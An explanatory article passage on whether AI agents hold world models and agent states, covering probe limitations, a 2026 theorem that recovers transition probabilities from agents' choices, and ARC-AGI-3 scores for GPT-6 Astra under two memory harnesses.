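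Even in an agent, a probe can find information that the policy ignores. A corridor robot could store the signal perfectly and still always turn left. The probe would recover the rewarded side from the robot's memory every time, but the robot would earn 1/2 on average. A better test is to change the stored bit halfway down the corridor and see whether the robot turns the other way.

A linear probe can also fit poorly when the memory holds everything the agent needs. The listening robot could act optimally on the number of "left" sounds minus the number of "right" ones. Its belief is a curved function of that difference: 0.5 at zero, 0.85 at one, 0.97 at two and 0.99 at three. The best straight line through the beliefs for differences from $-3$ to 3 gives an impossible probability of about 1.09 at three. The difference contains the same information as the belief, but not in a form that a linear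 probe can read exactly. A more powerful probe could fit the curve, but it may also calculate the belief itself. Given a memory that merely stores the whole history, it could learn to calculate a belief that the agent never calculated.

### What a theorem about capable agents proves

Another approach examines the agent's choices instead of its internals. In 2025, Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment from its actions. Their proof assumed that the agent sees the environment state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

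Suppose that whenever a robot tries to step forward from a certain square, it succeeds with probability 0.35. It receives an either-or goal:

- press button A now, and have at most $k$ of the next 20 attempts succeed; or
- press button B now, and have more than $k$ succeed.

After pressing a button, the robot cannot change its chance of success on each attempt, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. The probability of more than 6 successes is 58%, and the probability of more than 7 is 40%. A perfect agent therefore presses B for every $k$ up to 6 and A from 7 onwards. An observer who tries each $k$ in turn finds the largest $k$ for which the agent prefers B and divides it by 20, which gives an estimate of $6/20=0.30$.

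The agent need not be perfect. The theorem requires it to achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. With $\delta=0.2$, the agent in this example could switch a little early or late, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. For $n$ attempts, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta},$$

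where $p$ is the true probability. This is 0.23 for 20 attempts and 0.016 for 2,000. The proof needs $\delta$ below 1/2, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would always get at least half the highest possible probability, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes points out that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After pressing the button, the agent can wander at random. In a finite world where every state can be reached from every other, it will eventually make all 20 attempts, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it.

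The "world model" in the title is therefore a set of transition probabilities, not a record of where the agent is. In a world where all states look the same, an agent might know every probability and still have no idea which state it is in. The theorem gives no reason to expect the corridor robot to remember its signal. (The corridor does not even meet the conditions, because the rewarded side never changes during a run, so some states are out of reach.)

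The assumptions also exclude many other cases. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if there is a penalty for time, and that it doesn't hold if the goals refer to observations. For example, if every state gives the same observation, an agent can achieve every achievable goal about observations without knowing any transition probabilities. Most trained agents are closer to having goals about observations, since their designers usually can't reward them for something that no sensor detects.

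The theorem also assumes a competence very close to its conclusion. An agent that reliably picks the right button for every $k$ must have some grasp of $p$, because the task tests nothing else. Another theorem in the paper needs much simpler goals, such as a choice between several successes in a row and several failures in a row, and its error shrinks faster as the runs get longer. But it covers only deterministic agents, and they still have to be good at such goals. Neither theorem shows whether training produces this ability.

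### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading language model, with two kinds of memory. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A language model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can still see at the next step.

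According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness instead preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary. The foundation published scores on its semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort:

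| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of effort. When effort is matched, the gap is 36 points at max, 45 at high and about 80 at low. Effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but affects it a great deal with the Standard harness, as one would expect if the model has to work out much of the game again before every move. The score of 35.2% with no reasoning doesn't fit that explanation, since it is twice the score at low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of these differences could be luck.

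Astra took good notes. One of them read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the time, the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. The notebook therefore held an agent state, in a notation the model designed itself. The 62.7% is the score of an agent that had memory but had to decide for itself what to write down.

OpenAI had already run a similar comparison on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness that summer discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games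 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product, however, and although it reports that adding compaction improved on retaining the reasoning alone, it published a score only for the two together. The September harness may also have been different from this one.

Dropping old messages can remove information about the game that no later screen will provide. Discarding reasoning removes almost no information if the record of screens and moves is complete, because the model worked out its reasoning from that record and could do so again. The exception is an arbitrary choice, such as which of two equally good plans it was following. But the model does lose the computation it had already done. The full history is an adequate state in theory, but an agent that must reinterpret it before each move is much worse off than one that has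 already interpreted it.

Memory may explain all of Astra's gap if "memory" covers everything that a harness carries from one step to the next, which is how ARC Prize describes the difference between the two harnesses. ARC Prize also does not give models extra tools, such as code execution, unless it says so. But the gap reflects more than missing information. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. The benchmark also scores how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so some of the lost points may come from wasted moves in games that the model did solve. Separating these causes would require keeping the full record while discarding the reasoning, then doing the reverse, with several runs of each.

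Other results on the benchmark are even harder to attribute to memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The developers' harness let the model store notes in files, but it also provided a command line for writing and running programs. Astra did both in a similar setup that ARC Prize tried. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to predict their patrols and another to check its predictions against what it saw. Such tools don't guarantee success, however. In May 2026, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* with both memory and code execution scored 5.2% on the public games.
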